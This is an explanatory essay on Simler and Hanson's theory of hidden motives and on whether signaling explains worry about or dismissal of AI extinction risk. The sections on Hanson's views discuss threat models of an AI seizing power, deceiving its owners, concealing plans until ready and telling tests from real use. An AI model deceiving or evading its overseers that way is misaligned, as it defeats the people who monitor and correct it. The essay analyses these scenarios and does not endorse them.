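# Hidden motives and AI risk: Hanson and Simler's signaling account of why people worry or do not

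## What Simler and Hanson claim about hidden motives

*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) is a book about self-deception by Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argue that people are often wrong about why they do what they do. In their view, people see doctors, vote, give to charity and hold opinions partly to look good to others, mostly without knowing it. The "elephant" is this blind spot, named after the elephant in the room that nobody will mention. It conceals hidden motives, which are reasons that shape what a person does or believes but that the person does not admit, often not even to themselves.

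The book has no chapter on artificial intelligence, but its thesis is relevant because people disagree sharply about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and each side readily suspects the other of believing what suits it. AI-risk concern means believing that AI could cause such a catastrophe and acting or speaking on that belief. Dismissal means rejecting or ignoring the belief, with or without reasons. Hanson has argued about AI risk for years, mostly as a sceptic, but the theory of hidden motives has to be judged on other evidence.

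### From social norms to self-deception

The argument starts from competition, in which natural selection often rewards selfish behaviour. But humans live in groups whose norms punish open selfishness, and many of those norms depend on intention. People approve of kindness, for example, but call it flattery when it is meant to win a favour. Simler and Hanson (2018), in the chapters *Self-Deception* and *Counterfeit Reasons*, argue that a person who wants the benefits of selfishness without the punishment does better to hide the motive.

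So far this explains only why people would be discreet or lie about a motive, not why they would lose sight of it themselves. Simler and Hanson answer that lying is hard. A liar has to keep the story straight under questioning and fears exposure, and the fear shows in flushed skin, fidgeting or a cracking voice. Other people know that everyone has an incentive to lie, so they watch for it. Someone who sincerely believes the flattering account has no lie to give away. The idea comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who put it as "We deceive ourselves the better to deceive others."

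Simler and Hanson object to the explanation given by Freud and his followers, that self-deception protects a fragile ego from bad news. They find this a strange way to feel better, because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. A general who erases a mountain range from his map may feel better, but his army is still trapped. Simler and Hanson argue that self-deception has a benefit that makes up for this harm, which comes from how other people react. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's analysis of the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, because the other driver now believes that he can't turn. It follows that a false belief doesn't benefit its owner if nobody else ever hears about it. The harm is also smaller if one part of the mind keeps the accurate information and acts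 on it, while the part that deals with other people doesn't have it.

Simler and Hanson support their claim that people can be ignorant of their own reasons with experiments in which the experimenter knows the real cause. In one, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. Even under the best conditions, the men caught the switch only about a third of the time. Many of those who missed it gave concrete reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any. This is good evidence that people invent reasons without noticing, but not that the real cause was something discreditable. Simler and Hanson need their case studies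 to support that further claim.

### Signals and what they cost

People try to look good to others by sending signals, which are acts or statements that lead others to infer a trait such as loyalty, intelligence or care. Anyone can claim to be loyal, so observers need a reason to believe it. The usual answer in economics is a costly signal, which is informative because people who lack the trait find it harder or more expensive to send than people who have it.

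Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth 4 to anyone. A year of unpaid work for a cause is a burden of 2 to a sincere person, who half enjoys it, and 6 to an insincere person. The sincere person gains 4 − 2 = 2 by doing the work, while the insincere person would end up with 4 − 6 = −2 and so doesn't do it. Only sincere people do the work, so observers are right to infer sincerity from it. Now suppose wearing a badge is a burden of 1 to everyone. Everyone would gain 4 − 1 = 3 by wearing it, so everyone does, and observers learn nothing about the wearer from it. Raising the burden to 5 for everyone wouldn't help, because then nobody would wear the badge. The signal works when the reward is greater than the burden on sincere people but less than the burden on insincere people.

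Countersignaling means declining to give the usual signal in order to show that one does not need it. It works only if observers have other evidence. A stranger who skips the unpaid work looks insincere, but a woman whose friends already have good reason to think her sincere can set herself apart, by skipping it, from people who need it to win anyone's trust.

People don't have to make these calculations consciously. Through self-deception, a person can respond to the rewards for signaling while sincerely thinking about something else, such as getting well.

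### The medicine example

Medicine is a good test because its official motive, improving health, is so obvious. 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) introduces Hanson's suspicion that people also use medical care to prove that they care about each other. It gives the example of a king whose physicians went to extremes in treating him so that neither he nor the public could doubt their devotion. On this view, families do something similar for each other. If so, people will keep buying medicine past the point where it improves their health.

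The best-known evidence is an experiment that the research institute RAND ran in the United States between 1971 and 1982. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that RAND randomly assigned more than 7,700 people to different insurance plans for three to five years. Some got free care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of each bill, up to a yearly cap. Those who paid a share made one or two fewer doctor visits a year and had 20 percent fewer hospital stays than people with free care, and the 95 percent group spent about 30 percent less. Their health was generally no worse, except that the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on 4 of 30 conditions. The most serious of these was high blood pressure, for which RAND projected that free care would reduce deaths among those affected by about 10 percent. People who had to pay cut back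 on highly effective care about as much as on ineffective care.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness* (2024), thinks such trials were too weak to show much. Better insurance has to lead to more visits, then more diagnoses, then more treatment, and finally better health, and the effect shrinks at every step. His clearest case is Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to give out places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. About 17.5 percent of the insured group took diabetes drugs, against 12.5 percent of the others. The drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one percentage point, so this difference in use should have lowered the insured group's average by only about 0.05 points relative to the others. The trial's margin of error was 0.1 points in either direction. The investigators found no significant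 improvement, but they probably would have found none even if the drugs worked exactly as doctors believe.

Alexander also thought Hanson believed that medicine does not work at all. *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* denies this and quotes the book, in which Hanson and Simler credit vaccines and emergency care with saving many lives. They ask only whether, say, $7,000 a year of medicine does more for health than $5,000. Hanson holds that the extra medicine typically does little for its price. He trusts the insurance trials over studies of single treatments because researchers tend to publish favourable results. Alexander later accepted this position as reasonable, though he still disagreed about the trials.

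Newer evidence has made the example harder to use. *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (NBER, 2025) reports a study in which Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer followed 37.5 million low-income adults and compared states that widened access to Medicaid with states that did not. Enrolment rose by 12 percentage points more in the expanding states, and deaths fell by 2.5 percent relative to the others. If the whole effect fell on the new enrollees, their risk of dying dropped by about 21 percent (2.5 divided by 0.12). The study was not a randomised trial, and its subjects were poor, like the people whom free care helped in the RAND trial, so it does not show what extra spending does for a well-insured middle-class family. But the claim that people who get free care consume more of it and end up no healthier now needs qualification.

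Even if better trials showed that the extra medicine was useless, they would not show that people buy it to signal, because people who simply overrate medicine would also buy too much. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander suggests a similar explanation, that patients buy a good deal of care because it works and some that doesn't because they are not scientists and can't tell the difference. This would also explain why RAND's patients cut good and bad care alike. Signaling may still explain the excess, but the insurance trials don't favour it over ignorance.

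### Opinions, talk and "crony beliefs"

The chapters on politics and conversation matter more for disputes about AI, since they deal with what people say and believe. In politics the official motive is to get good policies. Yet one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about tariffs and may lose a lot by disagreeing with friends. Simler and Hanson conclude that political opinions serve largely to show loyalty to a group. They think loyalty also explains why some of those opinions are so strange. Believing the truth doesn't show loyalty, because everyone has reason to believe it anyway. They retell a Chinese parable in which the powerful Zhao Gao brings a deer to court and calls it a horse. The officials who agree show that they are loyal to him, and he has the others killed.

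Simler and Hanson argue that speakers in a conversation are showing off. If people talked only to exchange information, they would be keen to listen and reluctant to share what they know, but in practice they compete to speak. A person who can say something new and relevant on whatever topic comes up shows knowledge and quick thinking, which help listeners judge whether the speaker would be a useful friend or ally. The particular fact matters less than the evidence that the speaker could offer more like it. Someone talking for this reason will favour subjects that show their ability well, whether or not those subjects are the most important.

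Simler had already applied the same thinking to beliefs in general in *Crony Beliefs* (2016), which compares them to employees. A property developer in a corrupt town hires most of its staff for their ability, but it also hires the mayor's incompetent nephew to keep the mayor friendly. People keep a merit belief, like the competent staff, because acting on it turns out well, and they drop it when it doesn't. They keep a crony belief, like the nephew, because of the impression it makes on others, so they make allowances for it when it fails. Most beliefs bring some of each reward, and Simler uses the two labels for cases where one far outweighs the other.

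Philosophy Talk's *What are Crony Beliefs* raises doubt about whether anyone can form a belief because they want to have it. Simler's account doesn't require people to choose their beliefs. He describes a man who argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can do harm, and whose companions edged away from him. Simler thinks most people begin to doubt an opinion after enough reactions like that.

Simler also lists signs of a crony belief. The believer can't act on the belief in a way that would expose a mistake, likes to display it, is overconfident, won't bet on it, and takes a challenge personally. By these standards he accuses nearly every reader of a crony belief about climate change, whichever side they are on, because hardly anyone is personally affected by whether they are right about the climate, but other people judge them for what they say. The signs are suggestive at best, since someone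 who smells smoke will also talk about it loudly and with feeling. Simler's remedy is for people to judge each other by the accuracy of their beliefs, as he thought the members of Less Wrong, a web forum about rational thinking, had agreed to do.

### Limits and reception

Simler and Hanson qualify these claims in ways that matter when someone applies the theory to a particular person. In the *Hidden Motives* episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explains that the book is about "distal" motives, meaning causes far removed from the behaviour, such as the evolutionary pressures that shaped it. A patient may want only to get well and still have inherited habits that evolved for other reasons. Motives are also mixed. In the book, Hanson admits he used to say he only wanted his ideas to spread, until he noticed that he was annoyed when they spread without his name on them. He wanted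 the credit as well as the spread of his ideas.

The theory also cannot settle an individual case. Simler and Hanson concede that they can never be certain a particular reason is counterfeit. In *Crony Beliefs*, Simler says more bluntly that people posture for too many audiences, and for too many kinds of reward, for an outsider to know what caused a belief. He adds that crony beliefs need not be false, though he thinks they are false more often.

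It is less clear how much of life the theory covers. In the book, Simler and Hanson say only that hidden motives are more than a minor correction to the usual story. They admit that they have probably been selective with their evidence, and they expect most readers to accept about 70 percent of the book. Hanson went much further in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), where he told the economist Tyler Cowen that well over 90 percent of behaviour in rich societies comes down to signaling.

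Simler and Hanson had doubted that their thesis would ever be widely accepted, even among scholars. But on the day the book was released, Hanson reported in *Ten Could be Twenty or More* that every reviewer so far had accepted it. Reviewers accepted it easily partly because the idea was familiar. In the post *The Elephant in the Brain*, the blogger at Bayesian Investor thought much of the book would seem obvious to cynics, but valued it for its range and for applying its thesis to the reader too. The serious criticism has been about the evidence in particular chapters, especially the one on medicine, and about whether anyone can test explanations of this kind.

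Hanson had hoped that others would apply the method beyond the book's ten areas. In September 2026, he wrote in *What Hidden Motives Imply* that the book had sold more than 60,000 copies but few people had done so, and that he and Simler had not either. He suspects hidden motives here too. He argues that intellectuals have to reconcile what they do with the motives they profess, so they keep to topics where some respectable motive fits the details, and exposing hidden motives is not such a topic. He also mentions a more ordinary cause: reviewers classed the book as psychology, and experts in other fields mostly never reviewed it. Reluctance to touch the subject is also a poor explanation for why Hanson and Simler did not extend the method, since they had already written a book about hidden motives.

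## What Hanson says about AI risk and about those who fear it

Most of Hanson's writing on AI risk is about AI rather than the people who fear it. He argues that a sudden catastrophe is unlikely and that most work on preventing one should wait until the dangerous systems are closer. In 2023 he also tried to explain why other people are more afraid than he is. That explanation could be wrong even if his views on AI are right, and vice versa.

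### Foom and lumpy progress

The dispute goes back to the late 2000s, when Hanson shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's main argument then was about foom, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Hanson retold the argument in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. It held that people have to prepare now because nobody can predict when foom will begin or do much about it once it does. Hanson accepted this reasoning but thought that Yudkowsky and others overestimated the chance of foom.

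Hanson questions what he calls the lumpiness of progress, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, and Hanson agrees that a half-percent chance next year would be worth acting on. Now suppose it takes 100 advances in sequence, each of which could come at any time but takes two years on average. The total still averages 200 years, but the advances that come quickly mostly offset those that come slowly. The standard deviation falls from 200 years to 200/√100 = 20 years, and the chance of finishing next year is practically zero.

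Hanson thinks progress has mostly come in small steps. The most cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of all its citations, and the best locomotives of each period improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He granted that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a jump, but said it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

Both sides also appeal to human evolution. A reader commenting on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on Less Wrong, quotes Yudkowsky's view that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the brain's algorithms. Yudkowsky reasons that if a larger brain were enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner. Hanson follows researchers who credit culture and argue that early humans became somewhat better at watching, copying and communicating, until they passed a threshold and could build on each other's inventions.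 This account counts against a single secret of intelligence, but it gives Hanson less support than he needs, because a few modest improvements still let one species take over the planet. Small changes in design can therefore lead to a very large change in power.

### The case for waiting

If there is no foom, Hanson sees AI as a problem like most others, which people should tackle when it appears. By then they will know more, and money they have invested in the meantime will pay for more work. In the 2019 interview, he asked what people in the year 1000 could usefully have done about nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers study accidents that have never happened, but they work from a specific design. They can use the plans for a nuclear plant to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst. Hanson doubts that anyone can do this with an abstract description of a future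 AI.

Hanson thought some people should work on AI risk, partly so that someone would be asking whether the time had come to do more, but he thought 100 people thinking about it in the abstract would probably be enough. He objected more to how much the far larger number of people who think about the future focused on AI risk. He wanted them to explore other scenarios, such as the one in his book *The Age of Em*, about a world run by computer emulations of human brains.

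The case for waiting also depends on how far off the danger is. In 2019 Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He discounted AI researchers' usual answer of 40 or 50 years because their estimates were about twice as long when a survey asked how soon most people would lose their jobs. Progress since then has made a century look much too long. Hanson's rule was that people should build up a research field just before they need it. By that rule, they should start sooner if the forecast is shorter, even if progress is smooth.

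Waiting also assumes that the early problems will be small. Hanson's example is cars, which crash often but kill few people at a time, so people can learn from the crashes. He admits that some dangers are different but thinks they are unusual. The economist Roger Myerson is less willing to rely on early problems being small. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he urges people to work out AI's possible effects now, because they might otherwise discover the harm too late to avert it, though he isn't responding to Hanson.

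In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expects that if AI develops as energy and transport did, many firms will sell AIs of similar ability, and competition will limit the harm that any of them can do. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them where passengers are waiting, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI that runs a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but so might human managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards mostly work.

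Hanson was puzzled that many experts no longer expected foom but still thought AI risk was urgent. A Less Wrong reader pointed out in reply that people who expect gradual progress, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also fear that AIs will seize power, and asked Hanson which step in their stories he found implausible. Hanson had tried something like this in 2019. He took Christiano to be arguing that smarter agents are harder for their employers to control, and answered that economic research on such relationships doesn't support this. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that he had meant something else. Hanson's evidence about lumpiness is therefore a good reply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't address much of the later worry.

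### Whether the owners would notice

By 2023 Hanson was presenting foom as a chain of unlikely events. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post that followed a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, he called it "a coincidence of way too many unlikely factors". In his view, one AI would have to find a way to improve itself far faster than its rivals can, become better at nearly everything that matters, and manage its own vast internal workings better than large firms manage theirs. It would also have to be an agent with goals of its own, and those goals would have to turn against people without its owners noticing in time.

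The probability of the whole chain depends on whether its conditions are independent. Suppose there are five, each with a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, all five hold about 3 percent of the time (1/32). If the first makes each of the others 90 percent likely, the figure is about 33 percent (0.5 × 0.9⁴). *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in effect raises this objection. It argues that a superintelligent AI would find it easy to coordinate itself, and that even a system that didn't look like an agent would need only a small modification to become one. If so, most of Hanson's conditions would probably hold once the first did, and the argument is again about foom.

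Hanson's claim about the owners is easier to check against experience. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that the organisations that supply AIs usually monitor and test them in great detail, because testing is cheap and the organisations are liable for the damage. A reader commenting on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responded with examples from ordinary software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that most of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in another widely used piece of software, for about seven. A commenter on Hanson's side replied that firms watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. But an AI planning to take over would have no reason to upset customers before it was ready.

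These cases weaken Hanson's claim, since nobody was even trying to hide the flaws. But they don't show how long a leading AI could conceal something, because only one or two people maintained the encryption library and a company's most valuable AI gets far more attention. Hanson accepts that AIs may deceive people when they can get away with it. He recommends testing AIs in unusual situations and watching them more closely when conditions change quickly, as he does for humans. That works only as long as the AI can't tell a test from a real situation.

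### Fear of change and of unfamiliar minds

In the spring of 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made many people take AI seriously, Hanson wrote a blog post about why it frightened them. He had noticed over four decades that most people are vaguely hopeful about the future until someone describes it in detail, and then they recoil. Usually they can tell themselves that it is only science fiction, but he thought ChatGPT had made that harder.

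Hanson tried to show that the fear is really about change by arguing that people should expect much the same future without AI. He assumed that culture can greatly reshape what people value and do, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. These assumptions imply that people's descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps while the older generation is still alive and too weak to resist them. Hanson concluded that human descendants will also be "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for a system that doesn't share the values people want it to have.

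Hanson granted that foom differs from this future in some ways. The descendants are machines, which he didn't think mattered much, and the change is much faster, which he found implausible. A single conquering AI would also be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader replied that he had failed to highlight another difference, that all humans die in the foom story.

Another reader objected that he and his friends, like Yudkowsky, welcome new technology in general and fear only AI. This is a serious problem for Hanson's account, because if fear of change explained worry about AI, the people most worried would dislike other new technologies too. The account may fit the general public, whose reaction to nuclear power Hanson cites, but it fits Yudkowsky's circle badly.

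Prejudice against unfamiliar minds fits that circle better, because someone can love rockets and still distrust a machine that thinks. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* starts from a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. Hanson had heard that long discussion did not close the gap. He suggests that people differ mainly in how far they "other" AIs, or side with humans as "us" against AIs as "them". He compares this to partiality for one's own race or sex. His evidence is that people who worry more about AI also tend to expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive, to think that a shared human nature will keep their descendants' values within bounds, and to credit peace to goodwill rather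 than to law and competition.

That evidence is weak, because the same pattern would appear if nobody were prejudiced. Anyone who had concluded on other grounds that AIs would be selfish and deceptive ought to worry about them more. Hanson says the influence can run in both directions. He also applies the explanation to himself, suggesting that being on the autistic spectrum makes him more tolerant of strange ways of thinking, and adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong.

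*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), gives the fullest reply. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and people like him don't care that AI minds run on silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. He also argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain power, his neighbours aren't bigots for wanting to stop him. So the charge of prejudice holds only if AIs are no more dangerous than future humans, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't shown this. Hanson expects AIs to share many human values because their makers will design them for jobs humans do now, and he expects law to restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith doubts that fitting into the economy gives an AI human values, or that laws protecting humans will hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

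A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on another point, arguing that clever people could probably overpower everyone else but don't try, because they don't think of themselves as a group with shared interests. AIs, on this view, may be just as divided. But this is an argument about how AIs will behave, and it has to be right before anyone can attribute the fear of them to prejudice.

Carlsmith takes the comparison with human descendants more seriously. Hanson notes that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith answers that any generation will be glad of the values it has, so the better question is whether the Greeks would have been glad after full reflection. They would have been if Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with how values change. If he is right, people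 today might be horrified by their descendants' values even after full reflection, which would be a reason to worry about human descendants as well as AI. Carlsmith still shares Hanson's discomfort with controlling what later generations value.

### Status and false alarms

Hanson explains the fear of AI by motive, since he traces the belief to fear and prejudice instead of evidence, but he doesn't explain it as signaling. A signal needs an audience, and a person who recoils from metal minds would do so even if no one were watching. Hanson comes closest to group loyalty in Quillette, where he describes othering as an attempt to present a united front. But he treats that front as a way to win a conflict, not as a way for members to prove their loyalty to each other.

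Hanson mentions status only in passing when he discusses AI risk. In the AI Impacts interview, he described academia as "mainly about showing people credentialing impressiveness" and said that AI risk might suit academics if it gave them new theorems to prove, useful or not. He complained that people concerned about AI had stopped engaging with their longest-standing critics and were "most eager to engage the highest status people who criticize them". In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (2025), he wrote that the media and keynote speaking reward "more dramatic forecasts". These remarks address which topics academics choose, which critics get answers and which forecasts get attention, but not why a person would come to believe that AI could kill everyone. It is largely other people who have extended Hanson's method by applying the theory of *The Elephant in the Brain* to that belief.

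Hanson has said more about how warnings of AI risk might affect the public. In 2019 he compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had been saying for 50 years that its time had come. The public had learned to ignore them, and might go on ignoring them when they were finally right. Hanson thought that 100 experts could avoid this by saying, for example, that a pipe might break rather than that it will, but that they couldn't control what 100,000 fans said. So far the public has not stopped listening. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reported in September that the subject seemed to have "gone mainstream" after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic said there was a real risk of human extinction. This doesn't refute Hanson, who expected people to lose interest only after a predicted danger had failed to appear.

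### Hanson's posts since 2025

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, they argue that people can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or contraception, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill everyone. Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to human descendants, whom selection and culture will also change. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares see culture as a minor influence beside DNA. If they are right about that, his comparison fails, because human descendants will stay much closer to people today than AIs will.

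Hanson also doubts that an AI's training reveals nothing about what it will later want. Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of the review, argued that the human taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave humans a crude detector for useful food, which sweets set off. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism this way.

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, also from 2025, Hanson compared AI to steam power and electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because firms had to reorganise around them. He recalled that he had "gullibly" believed the hype when he left graduate school in 1984 to become an AI researcher. He now expected AI to take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or employment. That forecast is about economic effects, so it doesn't rule out dangerously capable AI arriving much earlier.

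Hanson's hopes for AI have changed more. He now worries about what he calls cultural drift, in which cultures change in ways that could bring down civilisation. In an undated post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is "a bit more optimistic" about this problem if human-level AI arrives in time. People resist letting capitalism run more of human life, but they may let it shape AIs, and competition would then weed out AI cultures that don't work. The plan fails if people love AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or fear them so much that they force AIs to keep human values. In 2023 he had worried that frightened voters would halt progress, and the same fear could now also prevent this particular use of AI.

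## How status, loyalty and sophistication could explain worry and dismissal

An opinion about AI can win a person admiration, show loyalty to a group, or make the person look clever. Both worrying about AI and dismissing the worry can bring these rewards, depending on who is listening. Critics on each side tend to notice only the other side's rewards, and they often confuse them with financial ones.

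### Marketing, cartels and money

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." But several commentators thought such warnings were marketing. The Canadian tech critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster get AI companies into the news and impress investors. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, called this "criti-hype", criticism that promotes a technology by exaggerating its power. David Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, published on the conservative site HotAir, thinks the companies want a cartel that is "too big to fail" so that they can escape financial ruin.

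These explanations mostly appeal to financial interest. A company profits from a warning if customers or regulators act on it, whatever they think of the person who gave it, and that person may know it is exaggerated. Signaling depends instead on what people think of the speaker, who may believe the warning. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, comes closer to Simler and Hanson, because he thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not" and that the danger may also be real. He reasons that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some emails. But a company with a weak product can give the same warning just as easily, so investors should learn little from it.

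Some people also have a financial reason to dismiss the danger, since strict rules would cost developers and investors a great deal. But money doesn't explain the views of the many people on both sides who have no stake in the industry, and signaling is a more plausible explanation for them.

### Praise for alarm and the fear of looking foolish

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng lists several financial motives for alarm, such as a wish to burden competitors with regulation, but he also describes motives closer to signaling. He has seen people start with mild warnings, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. They also feel obliged to stay consistent with the positions they have taken in public. Ng adds that alarm lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, which brings them moral standing as well as attention.

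Ng's account resembles Simler's story of the man at the picnic, but Ng describes praise strengthening an opinion, while Simler describes disapproval weakening one. Ng offers only his own observations, and the same people might have grown more alarmed because AI was improving quickly. It would help to know whether people whose early warnings won no praise changed their minds more slowly. Ng says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

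Dismissal can protect a person's status too. Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and treats embarrassment as an obstacle to taking its argument seriously. He finds the confidence of some passages smug and says it is "cringe" to anyone who doesn't already agree. He hopes readers will discuss the subject "on the merits, rather than just the vibes". Quirk himself thinks nobody should build superintelligent AI, though he doubts that it is certain to kill everyone.

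Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, illustrates the ridicule that worried people risk. He calls today's AI leaders "jittery and off-putting" and wants people to treat them as fringe activists with social and financial incentives of their own. Anyone who would hate to be described that way has a reason to keep quiet. But Sharp also argues about the danger itself, saying that a nuclear launch requires several people to cooperate and that most large companies and banks keep backups cut off from any network. He also recalls that in 2019 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was among the OpenAI researchers who thought the text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

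The GPT-2 episode suggests that the two sides don't face the same risk of embarrassment. Someone who predicts disaster can look foolish every year it doesn't happen, but nobody would survive to criticize someone who wrongly dismissed extinction. If the theory is right, people who mainly fear embarrassment should lean toward dismissal, and those who mainly want attention should lean toward alarm. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it.

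### Community, employer and party

Yudkowsky thinks the wish to fit in makes people understate the danger. He argues that the moderates who study AI risk are selected for believing nice-sounding, moderate things. His examples come from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety work. A 2021 forecast from that circle put human-level AI at around 2050, and Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky thinks such figures let people sound reasonable and enjoy each other's company. He grants that some other people simply love being extreme.

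Readers who disagreed replied that a forecast can fail because the question was hard, and that errors look more obvious in hindsight. One of them thought that Yudkowsky's confidence makes some of his followers more comfortable giving high estimates. If so, loyalty raises estimates in his circle just as he says it lowers them elsewhere, so the presence of loyalty doesn't show which group's estimates are less accurate.

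Loyalty to an employer should be easier to check, because an employee who wanted to please the company would presumably reassure the public. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly while still working there that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. That counts against simple loyalty to an employer. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and other safety researchers may admire candour, so a theorist could still describe his reply as loyal to the company or to those researchers. The loyalty explanation is useful only if the theorist names the group before looking at what the person said.

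Party loyalty fits the commentary of 2026 badly. Strom accuses Democrats of joining the alarm to control what AI tells people, which is a charge of seeking power more than of following the party. Marx shares Strom's suspicion of the companies' warnings but was writing for the left-leaning outlet Zeteo, which paired the essay with one by Soares arguing that the threat is real. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, noted that President Trump and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both just said that existing law could deal with much of the problem. These are a few prominent people, and ordinary voters may yet divide by party as the subject becomes more familiar.

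### Subtle opinions as signals of intelligence

Alexander's *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010) explains how an opinion can make someone look clever. He starts with how rich people spend money. The newly rich buy flashy things so that nobody will mistake them for the poor. Families with old money don't fear that mistake, so they countersignal by dressing plainly, which distinguishes them from the newly rich but makes them look more like the poor.

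Alexander thinks opinions follow the same pattern. If one side of a question has obvious arguments and the other depends on subtle ones, taking the subtle side shows intelligence, even if it is wrong. For example, any child knows that death is bad, so a person can seem wise by pointing out that it prevents overpopulation. Once enough people do this, someone who wants to seem cleverer still can go back to saying that death is bad. Alexander calls this person a meta-contrarian. He adds that the pattern only arises where the truth is hard to establish, since nobody tries to look clever by saying that 1 + 1 = 3.

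Alexander doesn't apply the pattern to AI in the essay, and it could apply in two ways. In one, the naive person fears robots because of films, the more sophisticated person explains that AI is only software, and the meta-contrarian has a difficult argument for fearing it after all. In the other, the naive person thinks of AI as a handy tool, the more sophisticated person has learned the argument that it could kill everyone, and the meta-contrarian dismisses that fear as fashionable. The most sophisticated position is worry in the first version and dismissal in the second, so the theory can't predict which side clever people will take unless it also specifies what their audience already believes.

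The sophistication explanation predicts that as AI-risk concern becomes more common, it should become less useful for showing intelligence, and people who want to stand out should move toward dismissal. A wave of sceptical essays followed Coxon's resignation, including those by Marx, Strom, Sharp and Lind. But columnists respond to whatever is in the news, and most of these writers give no sign of having been worried before. Better evidence would be people who stopped worrying as the worry became popular, without learning anything new about AI.

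### Audiences and details

We would expect a person who holds a view for the impression it makes, unlike a sincere believer, to change it when the audience changes, take little interest in its details, and prefer to express it in ways that require little effort or sacrifice. None of these signs is conclusive, because sincere people also choose their words for their listeners, and most can't explain the science behind everything they believe.

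Surveys give some indirect evidence about audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

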